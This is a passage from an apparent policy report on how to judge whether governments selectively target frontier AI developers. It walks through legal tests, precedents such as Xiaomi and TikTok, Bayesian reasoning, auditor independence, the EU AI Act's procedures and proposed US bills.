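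When comparing how officials treat two developers, it is easy to require too much similarity between their models or too little. The most capable model never has an exact match, so a very strict standard would let officials treat the leading developer however they liked. If the standard were very loose, every difference in treatment would look suspicious. An outsider can compare the leading developer with its closest rival and then with the next closest, and trust the result more if it stays the same.

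Counting all similar cases can also correct a first impression of selective treatment. According to a ruling on FindLaw, a defendant named Al Jibori claimed that prosecutors had singled out people from the Middle East. The trial judge found eight similar prosecutions in the period, five of them against people from Guyana, and dismissed his motion.

Officials may have a good reason for acting against only one of several similar companies. The law firm Reed Smith's *The Vindictive Prosecution Defense Back With a Vengeance* notes that the government encourages federal prosecutors to bring a few prominent cases to deter everyone else. An agency with a small staff might likewise start with the most widely used model. It should be able to show that it planned to deter other developers, and act against the next one if the first case doesn't deter them.

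A rival may also have avoided the same treatment because it cooperated, as OpenAI did when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6. Cooperation justifies milder treatment if it reduced the danger, but not if the company only kept quiet or accepted an unrelated demand.

There are so few frontier developers that there may be no similar company to compare against. In that case, the government's treatment of a company can be compared with how it treated the same company in the past. The Pentagon worked with Anthropic for about two years under the same two limits that it later treated as a threat, so something other than the limits must have changed. The change could be innocent, though, such as a more capable model or a plan to use it in combat.

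### Timing and officials' words

An action soon after a public criticism is weaker evidence of selective use if the company criticises the government often, because an unrelated action could easily fall soon after one of its statements. If a company publishes one critical statement a month, evenly spaced, then on about 46% of days it will have published one in the previous two weeks. An action ten days after such a statement is therefore weak evidence, but it would be much stronger if the company had criticised the government only once in five years.

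The outsider should also list the security events around the same date. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter arrived two days after Amodei's essay on AI regulation, but also three days after the models' release and a day after Amazon's reported warning. The essay's date is therefore very weak evidence that the letter was retaliation.

A long gap between a dispute and an official's action does not rule out retaliation, because the official may have had to wait for the power to act. President Trump acted against Chris Krebs more than four years after Krebs rejected his claims about the 2020 election, but less than three months after returning to office.

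Officials' statements are the most direct evidence of motive. A statement counts most when the person who made the decision said it beforehand and mentioned the company's speech. Defense Secretary Hegseth's post celebrating the June export controls is weaker evidence, because Lutnick signed the order and press accounts do not place Hegseth in the discussions. Hostile statements also do not prove that a decision was unjustified, since an official who dislikes a company can still be right about its product.

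Another drawback of relying on statements is that it mainly catches careless officials, since discreet ones leave nothing to quote. Even when hostility is very open, a court may never rule on it. In *Comey, James, and ‘Animus Through a Megaphone’*, Molly Roberts (2025) described motions by two opponents of President Trump, former FBI director James Comey and New York attorney general Letitia James, to dismiss criminal charges against them. James's lawyers cited "six years of direct evidence of genuine animus". A judge dismissed both indictments in November 2025 because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful, without ruling on whether the statements were enough.

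When a developer warns about its own model, officials can quote the warning, which makes a later restriction easier to justify, whatever their real reason. EFF is sympathetic to Anthropic but says the company added to public anxiety by first claiming that Mythos was too dangerous to release.

### Fit, skipped steps and milder options

A measure fits its stated risk badly if it covers people who don't pose the risk or leaves out people who do. The June order did both, since it depended on users' nationality rather than on what they did with the models. A poor fit suggests that officials had another aim, but it can also result from haste, because officials who write an order in one evening tend to make it too broad.

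Fit also depends on how broadly the law defines the risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, quotes the majority as looking at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A good fit with a definition that broad is weak evidence of the official's motive.

Officials' later actions can reveal more about their motives than the order itself. If they wanted to remove a danger, they should stop making demands once it is gone. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable once the new filter had passed its test, which supports the reason it had given, but it also obtained a promise about future models, which does not.

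A skipped procedure suggests selective use only if the agency normally follows it. The Commerce Department's private letters to exporters take effect without notice, so the lack of notice in June was ordinary for that power. It was less ordinary for Emil Michael to write the Pentagon's risk assessment himself while negotiating with the company he was assessing. Emergencies explain some shortcuts, but an official with a real emergency can usually describe it afterwards and complete the missing steps. Careful officials can also follow every step after they have already made up their minds, so following procedure doesn't rule out selective use.

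Finally, the outsider should ask whether a milder measure would have dealt with the same risk, and whether officials considered it at the time. This check is unfair to officials if it relies on facts they did not have. A milder measure may also have already failed. If David Sacks's account of June is right, officials made a request to Anthropic before they ordered anything.

### What chance alone can produce

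Two actions are very few to infer a pattern from, even if both are against the same company. Suppose there are six developers and the government acts twice, choosing each target at random. The chance that both actions hit one company named in advance is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, just under 3%. The chance that both hit the same company, whichever it is, is six times as large, 1/6 or about 17%.

Which figure to use depends on when the suspicion began. Someone who predicted before March 2026 that the government would go after Anthropic could use 1/36. If the Pentagon's designation prompted the suspicion, it can't also count as evidence for it. That leaves only the June export controls as a test, and they had a one in six chance of hitting Anthropic if the target was random.

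The leading developer is the most likely target of a security measure. Suppose each action independently has a 50% chance of hitting the leader and a 10% chance of hitting each of the other five companies. Both actions would then hit the leader 25% of the time and hit the same company 30% of the time. Neither result would be surprising even if the government had no grudge against any company.

The total number of actions also matters. If the government takes four actions, each against one of six developers chosen at random, the chance that at least one developer is targeted more than once is about 72%. A critic who cites the two actions against Anthropic should therefore also count the White House's request to OpenAI and the FTC's demands to both companies.

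These calculations show only how easily a pattern can arise even when the government holds no grudge. The Pentagon's stated reasons for its designation are much better evidence of its motive than the number of times the government acted.

### How far one sign should change a reader's mind

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a piece of evidence should change an earlier estimate. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an action was retaliation, then learns that the official insulted the company a week earlier. Assume such an insult comes before 60% of retaliatory actions and 10% of ordinary ones.

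Out of 100 actions, 20 would be retaliation, and 12 of those would follow an insult. The other 80 would be ordinary, and 8 of those would follow an insult. So 12 of the 20 actions that follow an insult would be retaliation, and learning that an insult came first should raise the reader's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 20% to 60%.

The answer changes a great deal with the inputs. The table keeps the 60% figure for retaliation and varies the other two.

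| Starting belief in retaliation | Sign appears in 10% of ordinary cases | Sign appears in 30% of ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 10% |
| 20% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 86% | 67% |

People who disagree about a case often disagree about how likely selective use was before they saw any evidence, and evidence from the case itself can't settle that. Readers tend to neglect how often the same sign appears in ordinary security decisions, though that is easier to check. If an official insults many companies, including ones he never acts against, his insults are weak evidence of why he acted against a particular one.

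A second sign strengthens the case only if it is at least partly independent of the first. Starting from 20%, two independent signs as strong as the insult would raise the estimate to 90%. But an insult and suspicious timing may both come from the same quarrel, in which case the timing adds little. The calculation also treats retaliation and security as mutually exclusive motives, although an official can have both. If he does, the test is whether he would have done the same thing without the grudge.

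### The pretext test

American courts have turned some of these checks into legal tests. The most important one for pretext comes from the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to ask about citizenship in the next census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

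Commerce Department documents cast doubt on Secretary Wilbur Ross's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census, which was that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no hint that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director saw it as his job to "find the best rationale" and first approached two offices that do not enforce the Act. The Justice Department showed interest only after Ross contacted the attorney general, and Commerce staff helped with its formal request. The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data it said it needed.

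Five justices concluded that the only reason Ross had given seemed contrived. They also set limits that would help the government in most AI cases. A court may not reject a stated reason just because officials also had unstated ones, or because politics influenced the decision. It normally looks only at the file the agency compiled, and may question officials' thinking only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

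The majority ruled against Ross even though it found nothing wrong with any single step his department had taken. It sent the decision back for a better explanation, but did not hold that the citizenship question itself was unlawful. A developer that won on the same ground might therefore see the agency restrict its model again with more careful reasons.

Justice Clarence Thomas warned in dissent that opponents of almost any policy can allege a hidden motive, and that courts could end up in an "endless morass of discovery". His concern is fair, since nearly every action against a large company will have a political critic. But the evidence in this case was unusually strong. The plaintiffs obtained more than 12,000 pages of internal material after the government filed a memo showing that its first account was incomplete, and few companies will get comparable evidence.

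The test also would not help a developer facing export controls, because it comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted those controls from the Act's rules on court review.

### Unequal treatment of a single party

A company can argue instead that the government violated its constitutional right to equal protection. Most of these claims concern groups, such as a race or a religion, but in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000) the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a single person, a "class of one", to bring one. Grace Olech and her husband had asked their village to connect their home to the water supply. The village demanded access to a 33-foot strip of their land, although it asked other owners for 15 feet. It dropped the demand after three months. Olech said that officials were angry because she had won an earlier lawsuit against them.

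The justices let her case go ahead on the unequal demand alone. She had to show that the village had intentionally and without a rational basis treated her differently from similarly placed owners, but she did not have to prove ill will. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result partly because she had alleged ill will. He feared that without that element, every mistaken zoning decision could become a constitutional case.

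The test is demanding even though a developer does not have to prove a motive. In another property case on FindLaw, a federal appeals court required the owner to show that a village's actions lacked "any conceivable rational basis" and called this "a heavy lift". Government lawyers may therefore win with a reason that nobody considered at the time. The pretext test is stricter on officials in this respect, because they must rely on the explanation they gave.

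The U.S. Supreme Court's *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008) narrowed these claims further. Anup Engquist, a public employee, persuaded a jury that a supervisor and a co-worker had treated her worse than similar employees for arbitrary, vindictive or malicious reasons. The justices held that public employees could not bring class-of-one claims. Chief Justice Roberts gave the example of a police officer who can stop only some of the speeding drivers on a highway. A driver who gets a ticket cannot complain that others were not ticketed.

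Roberts distinguished Olech's case because her village had a clear standard, 15 feet, and had visibly departed from it. If the government publishes a threshold for frontier AI models and applies it to one model but not to another that also exceeds it, the first model's developer can point to a similar departure. If the threshold is secret or the official decides case by case, the developer's position is closer to that of Roberts's speeding driver. *Engquist* was only about employment, but the government could also use its reasoning to defend a choice of supplier, because it has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator.

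### Selective and vindictive prosecution

A developer that defied an export order could face criminal charges and might then claim prosecutors had singled it out. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant has to prove that the policy behind a prosecution had both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. The defendants in that case were black men charged with crack cocaine offences, who said prosecutors had chosen them because of their race.

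The defendants lost before they could see the government's files. The justices required credible evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of other races and had not, and the defendants had too little. Such evidence is hard to get because the best of it is usually in the files the defendant wants to see. A company accused after a secret model test would have the same problem, since it could not show that a rival's model did equally badly.

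The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prosecutorial Discretion* (2025) distinguishes selective prosecution from vindictive prosecution, which punishes someone for using a legal right. A claim of vindictive prosecution fits a developer that was charged after suing or criticising the government. The defendant has to show a "realistic likelihood" of vindictiveness, while a claim of selective prosecution needs "clear evidence". Both claims have to overcome the presumption of regularity, under which judges assume that officials have done their duty properly.

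### Why claimants seldom win

Requests to dismiss criminal cases on these grounds overwhelmingly fail, according to Cole's *Donald Trump's own words could doom the criminal case against James Comey*. Donald Trump and Hunter Biden both made such requests and lost. Civil claims are not much easier to win. In his dissent in *Engquist*, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that judges dismissed all but a handful of class-of-one claims well before trial.

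The presumption of regularity has much the same effect as a low starting belief in retaliation, although judges do not use Bayes' rule. If a judge began with a 5% belief in retaliation, an insult of the strength described above would raise it only to 24%. Raising it to 50% would require evidence 19 times as likely under retaliation as under an ordinary decision, and raising it to 75% would require evidence 57 times as likely. Claimants rarely find evidence that strong without the government's internal messages.

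In security cases, courts also defer to officials, and some of the evidence is secret. A frontier developer has few similar companies to compare its treatment with, and officials can nearly always describe some real difference between two models.

Much of this strictness is justified. Every company that loses a contract or fails a test can find another that did better. If each could question officials under oath, agencies would spend their time on lawsuits, and foreign governments might learn from the lawsuits how the United States chooses its targets. The majority in *Engquist* accepted that few claimants would win but worried about the burden of searching for those few.

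A company's loss in court is weak evidence that officials treated it fairly, because it often means only that the company could not prove its case. Members of Congress, inspectors general and journalists do not have to apply the courts' standard of proof, so they can reasonably ask officials to explain a decision even when the evidence would not win a lawsuit.

### Earlier security actions against named companies

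Five companies with foreign owners have tested these limits in court since 2012.

| Company | Government action | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralls | President Obama ordered it to sell four wind farm companies | Partial win, 2014 | It had not seen the unclassified evidence |
| Kaspersky | Congress barred its software from federal computers | Loss, 2018 | The law was a protective measure, not a punishment |
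| Xiaomi | The Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company | Preliminary win, 2021 | Weak evidence and too broad a reading of the statute |
| Luokung | The same listing | Preliminary win, 2021 | Much the same reasons |
| TikTok | Congress required its Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban | Loss, 2025 | The risk to Americans' data |

Ralls had the best examples of similar projects to compare with its own. The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) describes four planned wind farms in Oregon, one inside airspace where the Navy trained and the others within seven miles of it. Ralls claimed that dozens if not hundreds of foreign-made and foreign-owned turbines already stood in or near the same airspace, and the government conceded that other foreign-owned turbines were nearby. A Greek company's American subsidiary had owned the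 same four projects from 2010 to 2012.

Ralls differed from these owners because it belonged to two Chinese nationals who were executives of the Sany group, a Chinese manufacturer. A security official could reasonably worry more about a Chinese owner near a Navy training area than a Greek one, so the other owners were comparable in location but not in nationality, which was probably what mattered. No court weighed the comparison, because the trial judge held that the statute barred review of the equal-protection claim and the appeal was about fair procedure.

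After Ralls won that appeal, the trial judge ordered the committee to hand over its unclassified findings, accept a written rebuttal and send the president a new recommendation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* notes that the company had no right to the classified material. The judge's order came more than two years after President Obama's. A frontier model would not survive such a delay, though a wind farm may.

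Kaspersky argued that Congress had passed a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because Congress had good reason to protect federal computers from software that the Russian government might exploit, and naming one company did not make that protection a punishment. Kaspersky had also challenged an earlier Department of Homeland Security order, but winning that case would not have helped while the law remained in force. Anthropic is in a similar position because it faces two designations. However, it could not have used Kaspersky's argument, because the ban on bills of attainder applies to legislatures and Hegseth acted without Congress.

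The Xiaomi ruling is the most useful model for an outsider. The Pentagon listed the phone maker in January 2021, six days before Trump's first term ended, and the listing would have stopped Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon based its decision on the company's spending on 5G and artificial intelligence and on an award its founder had received from a Chinese ministry. Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that such technology was becoming standard in consumer electronics and that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the same award. The Pentagon's criteria would therefore have applied to many ordinary businesses.

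Contreras also doubted the urgency, because the Pentagon had barely used the statute for nearly two decades. He did not have to decide whether anyone disliked Xiaomi. Two months later he blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping-software company, again finding that the Pentagon had read the statute too broadly. The Pentagon agreed to take Xiaomi off the list that May.

TikTok argued that Congress had singled it out although other apps also collect personal data. The Supreme Court accepted the different treatment because TikTok had both about 170 million American users and an owner subject to Chinese control. Congress had also worried that China could secretly influence what users saw, a reason that raised harder free-speech questions. The justices avoided those questions by concluding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Courts in retaliation cases similarly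 ask whether the government would have acted without the suspect reason.

None of the five won by proving a bad motive. The three that had some success showed that the executive had withheld evidence or had too little of it. A company can often show this from public documents. The two that lost faced laws that Congress had debated and passed. These cases are only a partial guide for an American developer, because foreign ownership gave the government a plausible security reason from the start in all five.

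### Krebs, SentinelOne and the law firms

The April 2025 memorandum on Krebs looks bad on most of the six checks. It suspended the clearances of his colleagues at SentinelOne, although the complaint was about his own conduct and Trump could have revoked only Krebs's clearance. It also did this before the review meant to judge whether the colleagues should keep their clearances. The government identified no risk that SentinelOne's other employees posed, though it could argue that the president has wide power over classified information and may pause access as a precaution.

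SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances, so the direct loss was small. The larger pressure probably came from the message that a firm could lose its standing with the government for employing a critic of the president. Neither Krebs nor the company appears to have challenged the memorandum in court, so no judge has ruled on it.

The 2025 orders against law firms went much further. Besides suspending clearances, they limited lawyers' access to federal buildings and directed agencies to make contractors disclose any business with the firms. The disclosure requirement pressured the firms' clients, somewhat as Hegseth's boycott later pressured Anthropic's. The orders included open complaints about clients the firms had represented and lawyers they had hired.

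Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued. Four judges in Washington, two appointed by Republican presidents and two by Democrats, struck down the orders in May and June 2025. The president had put his motive in writing, so the judges had little need to infer it. The government appealed all four rulings, so they may not be final.

Trump withdrew his order against another firm, Paul Weiss, within a week of issuing it, after the firm promised $40 million of free legal work for causes they both supported. The firm also agreed to an audit of its employment practices, which addressed one complaint in the order. But free legal work could not make its lawyers safer to trust with secrets, so any security risk they posed before the deal would have remained after it.

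### Political favour in large numbers of decisions

Researchers who compare thousands of similar decisions can sometimes find favouritism that no single company could prove. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas did this with companies' requests to exempt products from the tariffs that Trump imposed on Chinese goods from 2018. The Office of the US Trade Representative decided each request separately and had wide discretion.

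Their sample included about 7,000 requests from listed companies, and officials approved roughly 15%. The researchers used regressions to relate approval to each company's past campaign donations, holding other features of the company and the request constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans was associated with a chance of approval about four percentage points higher, and the same increase in donations to Democrats with a chance about three points lower. Those differences are about a quarter and a fifth of the 15% approval rate.

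The stronger evidence of favoritism is that companies did worse if they gave to Democrats. Republican donors might do better because their money buys meetings at which they can explain a good case, but that would not explain why giving to Democrats hurt. The study still cannot prove that officials considered donations, because companies choose whom to support, and those that give to Republicans may belong to industries the administration wanted to protect for other reasons.

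Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2020), in *The Politics of M&A Antitrust*, found that companies based in the districts of powerful members of Congress tended to get better results in merger reviews if those members sat on the committees that oversee the antitrust agencies. To test whether the politicians were the cause, they used events that changed a company's link to a politician for reasons unrelated to its merger, which makes their conclusion more convincing than a simple correlation would be. But the study is about favour from Congress, and a president who wants to punish a company has different and more direct means.

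Both studies show that political ties can affect decisions that are supposed to depend on the merits. Neither measured security decisions, in which officials may be more careful because mistakes can cost lives, or less careful because fewer people can check their work. The same method would not currently work for frontier AI, because the American government has taken only a handful of public actions against frontier developers. Detecting a gap of four percentage points between two groups of companies, starting from an approval rate of 15%, would require about 1,400 decisions in each group.

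## Writing safeguards into law and adding outside checks

Lawsuits over the selective use of government power seldom succeed, but lawmakers, regulators and the White House have come up with other checks. They can be compared fairly by what each would have done about the two actions against Anthropic (the June export controls and the Pentagon's designations), and by how much each would have slowed the government or exposed its secrets if the danger had been real.

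| Safeguard | Could it stop a selective action? | Could it correct one afterwards? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body in statute | Rarely; testers join the discussion without a vote | Little | Limits on using test data could block a justified order |
| Licensed auditors | Rarely | A second opinion in about two weeks | More people see unreleased models |
| EU procedure | Sometimes, through written reasons and a hearing | Yes, but often years later | Ten working days, unless the case is urgent |
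| White House Accord | No | No | Very little |
| State audit laws | No | Records outside federal control | Repeated audits |
| Industry body | Perhaps, if officials must go through it | Perhaps, through appeals | Rivals learn each other's weaknesses |
| Congressional committees | Rarely | By exposing it or cutting off money | Months, and more people with access to secrets |
| Inspectors general | Rarely | By exposing it | Months or years |
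| Judges | Sometimes | Yes | Weeks, and some sharing of secret evidence |

### Putting the testers in statute

The narrowest American proposal is the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would give CAISI a legal basis and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June with cosponsors from both parties, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The committee put off any change to the funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress has not enacted the bill.

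A clause in the bill's June text would require the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Had the clause been in force that month, CAISI would have had a regular place in the argument over Mythos and Fable. But the director would have no vote, and the bill does not protect the director from removal.

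Another clause, which could have had a larger effect, would have barred any government from using information a developer gave the center to regulate the developer's related activity. Read broadly, it would have stopped the Commerce Department from basing an export order on a test that Anthropic had agreed to. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the June order was based on a government evaluation. Read narrowly, the clause would cover only what the developer hands over, and officials could still use the center's own findings. Neither reading would cover Amazon's reported tip.

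The broad reading could be dangerous because, if the center found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, officials would have to discover the same fact some other way before they could act. Congress could instead let officials use a test result in an order if they showed the developer the result and ran the same test on comparable models.

The bill would not have ended the halt on CAISI's model assessments. It says the director "may" publish an evaluation, so a superior could still tell the director not to. It also requires the developer's consent before the center publishes information the developer supplied, and a company might withhold consent to block an embarrassing report. The bill does require the center to publish, within 180 days, a definition of the systems it covers. That would help outsiders see which developers the center had left out, though the NSA's separate threshold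 would stay secret.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, about twice CAISI's regular budget, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Transformer reported that lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule barred amendments above a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The Commerce Secretary could, but would not have to, study whether to move CAISI within the Commerce Department. That study would not settle whether CAISI belongs in the Department of Energy. The section of the bill containing these provisions would expire after five years.

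Transformer expects a statute to help insulate CAISI from political influence. A statute would be worth having because it would stop a president from abolishing the center on his own, but he could still ignore its findings or replace its director.

S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and have it use blind evaluations where feasible, so that testers would not know whose model they were testing. The House bill lacks this inexpensive safeguard. Blinding is difficult with chatbots, which often name their developer when asked, but the people who score the answers could at least work from transcripts with the names removed.

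### Licensed auditors and the larger bills

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more ambitious draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and have CAISI license private auditors. A developer would need an auditor if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and it and its affiliates had together earned over $500 million the year before. The auditor would see unredacted records, interview staff and report to CAISI's director on whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks.

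ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted that the draft looked unlikely to pass, and Transformer blamed a clause that would override state laws. On 23 July, the draft's sponsors and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Congress was still considering it in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

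Under the draft's timetable, an auditor who concluded on 12 June that Fable's safeguards no longer worked would have had seven days to tell CAISI. Anthropic would then have had seven more days to respond and attach the auditor's signed opinion of its fix. An outside view of the jailbreak would have been available by 26 June, four days before the government lifted its controls. This would not have stopped Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order, because the draft does not require a restriction to wait for an auditor.

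An auditor would have been less useful in the Pentagon case. It could have confirmed Anthropic's claim that it had no way to change a model already running on Pentagon systems, but the draft has auditors focus on catastrophic risk and excludes risks from the federal government's own lawful activity.

The draft would also give officials new ways to single out a company. CAISI's director could order an extra audit of one developer after a safety incident or a major change to a model, or to check that the developer was complying. The clause does not require written reasons. The director would also have to revoke the licence of an auditor that could not reliably verify safety. That is sensible, but an auditor that had just cleared an unpopular developer might worry that the director would use the power against it. Congress could require written reasons for both decisions and let a company or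 auditor appeal to someone outside the Commerce Department.

Supporters argue that the government needs a standing system because it has been improvising. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* cites the June order as an example of the uncertainty created by the lack of a clear statute. A member of the Carnegie Endowment's technology team, quoted in Capitol Releases, saw federal third-party evaluation as a way to get beyond "exec branch scrambles".

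The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The potential harm would have to include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic says the Fable jailbreak exposed a few minor, known flaws, which would probably not meet that standard. Lutnick could have argued that a foreign intelligence service might use the same technique to find flaws in a power grid, but he would have had to show that the threat was imminent.

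Strict limits on a new power won't protect companies if officials can still use an older power with looser limits. Lutnick could have sent his export-control letter even with the FRONTIER Act in force, unless the act prevented it. Congress would need to make the new procedure the only way to restrict a domestic model for that kind of risk.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Under the draft, each developer would choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was about 59%.

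For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a polluting plant as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change helped. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a company controls its models well, and a lenient AI auditor would probably be harder to catch.

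The American draft has some protections. Applicants would have to show their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding, and they could lose their licence if they stopped being independent. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also lists a weakness: auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. This immunity might persuade more firms to do audits, but it removes one reason to be careful.

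The draft already lets CAISI collect fees from large developers. Congress could allow it to pay auditors from those fees and assign them to developers at random. Random assignment would keep an official from choosing the harshest auditor for a company he disliked.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private auditors are more agile than a federal regulator. This is plausible for technical work, because a private firm can pay more and hire faster. But the government can still pressure private firms, and the FTC's investigation already covers METR as well as the developers.

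### The European Union's procedure

The European Union has gone further than the United States in setting out what officials must do before they penalise a developer. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the union's executive, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the AI Act. The Commission must first find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the relevant rules, gave the Commission false or incomplete information, refused it access to a model or ignored a measure it had requested.

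Before the European Commission decides whether to fine a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to be heard. The fine must be proportionate and reflect how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The provider can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine. This means the judges can cancel, reduce or increase it, not just check whether the Commission's amount was reasonable. Their powers are much broader than those of an American judge reviewing an export control.

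Article 93 is a closer comparison with the June order than a fine, which punishes a past breach. It lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any resulting commitments binding. The AI Act also gives the provider procedural rights borrowed from the EU's product safety rules. Officials must state the exact grounds for the measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to reply. In an urgent case they can act first, but they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

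Under these rules, Lutnick would have had to explain the June order in enough detail for Anthropic to answer it. He could still have acted on 12 June if he had treated the case as urgent; otherwise, the ten working days would have ended on 26 June. The Pentagon dispute would have gone much the same way in Europe, because the AI Act leaves military uses and national security to the member states.

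The European Commission is a political body. National governments nominate its members, who set industrial policy and handle trade talks. The same body also investigates AI developers through its AI Office. The Commission wants a stronger European AI industry, so it could be tempted to go easier on a European company such as Mistral than on an American one. There is also some evidence that politics can affect when it acts. In September 2025 it postponed a fine on Google, reportedly because the trade commissioner objected during tariff talks with the United States, and fined the company €2.95 billion a few days later.

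A defender of the Commission would reply that commissioners decide as a group, that the treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government, and that the court is independent of them. Lawyers can also compare the Commission's written findings across companies. These are good safeguards against an unfair fine, but they are weaker if the Commission never opens a case against a favoured company, because then there are no findings to compare.

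The court can also be slow. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its position in the chip market, and the court did not annul the fine until 2022. A company can ask the court to suspend a decision while the case is pending, but it has to show that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. A frontier developer could show this more easily for an order to withdraw a model than for a fine, which the Commission can repay.

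### The White House Accord

The United States has chosen a voluntary approach for now. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, in training and in use, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor is to assess both the monitoring and the internal team's checks. The team and the auditor are to report to an independent board committee.

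The commitments have no legal force. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out that the text does not call for immediate legislation and suggests only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

CNA reported that at their December meeting with officials, the companies agreed to have the internal team in place and announce a process for the controls by 31 December, which is also the deadline for hiring auditors. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should also be meeting by then. Because the auditors are due a month before the standards, the first audits may be hard to compare.

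The Accord would not have stopped either action against Anthropic, because the companies made all four commitments and officials promised nothing about how they would use their powers. It might also give officials another way to target a company, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deceptive, and promises this general are easy to break. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which is overseeing the Accord.

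The administration could reply that the Accord took effect far sooner than a statute would have and made companies start work that a later law could require. That is a fair point about safety. To also make the Accord fairer to companies, the administration could publish one checklist for the six signatories and report on the progress of all six on the same day. Some important developers, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign, so officials have fewer promises to use against them.

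### State audit laws

Some states now require by law measures that are voluntary under the Accord. Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits to the state's rules for developers, going beyond the transparency plans and incident reports that other states require. According to Crowell & Moring, California enacted laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. These appear to be SB 813 and AB 1405. Earlier versions of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify models and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct.

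Audits under state law could produce a record that no federal official controls. If federal officials claimed that one company's safeguards were unusually weak, audits of several companies under the same Illinois rules might support or undermine the claim. States could not have lifted the June order, though, because export controls are a federal matter. State officials also have political enemies. A developer may also have to pay for several similar audits.

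For three years, the Great American AI Act draft would override state laws that specifically target model development. In exchange, state attorneys general could request the federal audit reports, so officials from the party opposing the administration would often see the same reports as federal officials. The attorneys general could also sue over violations of the draft's transparency rules, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would block theirs or put it on hold. An administration that wanted to protect a friendly developer could therefore file a weak case first. Congress could close this gap by letting a judge decide whether the federal case was serious enough to put the state's case on hold.

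### An industry body that writes its own rules

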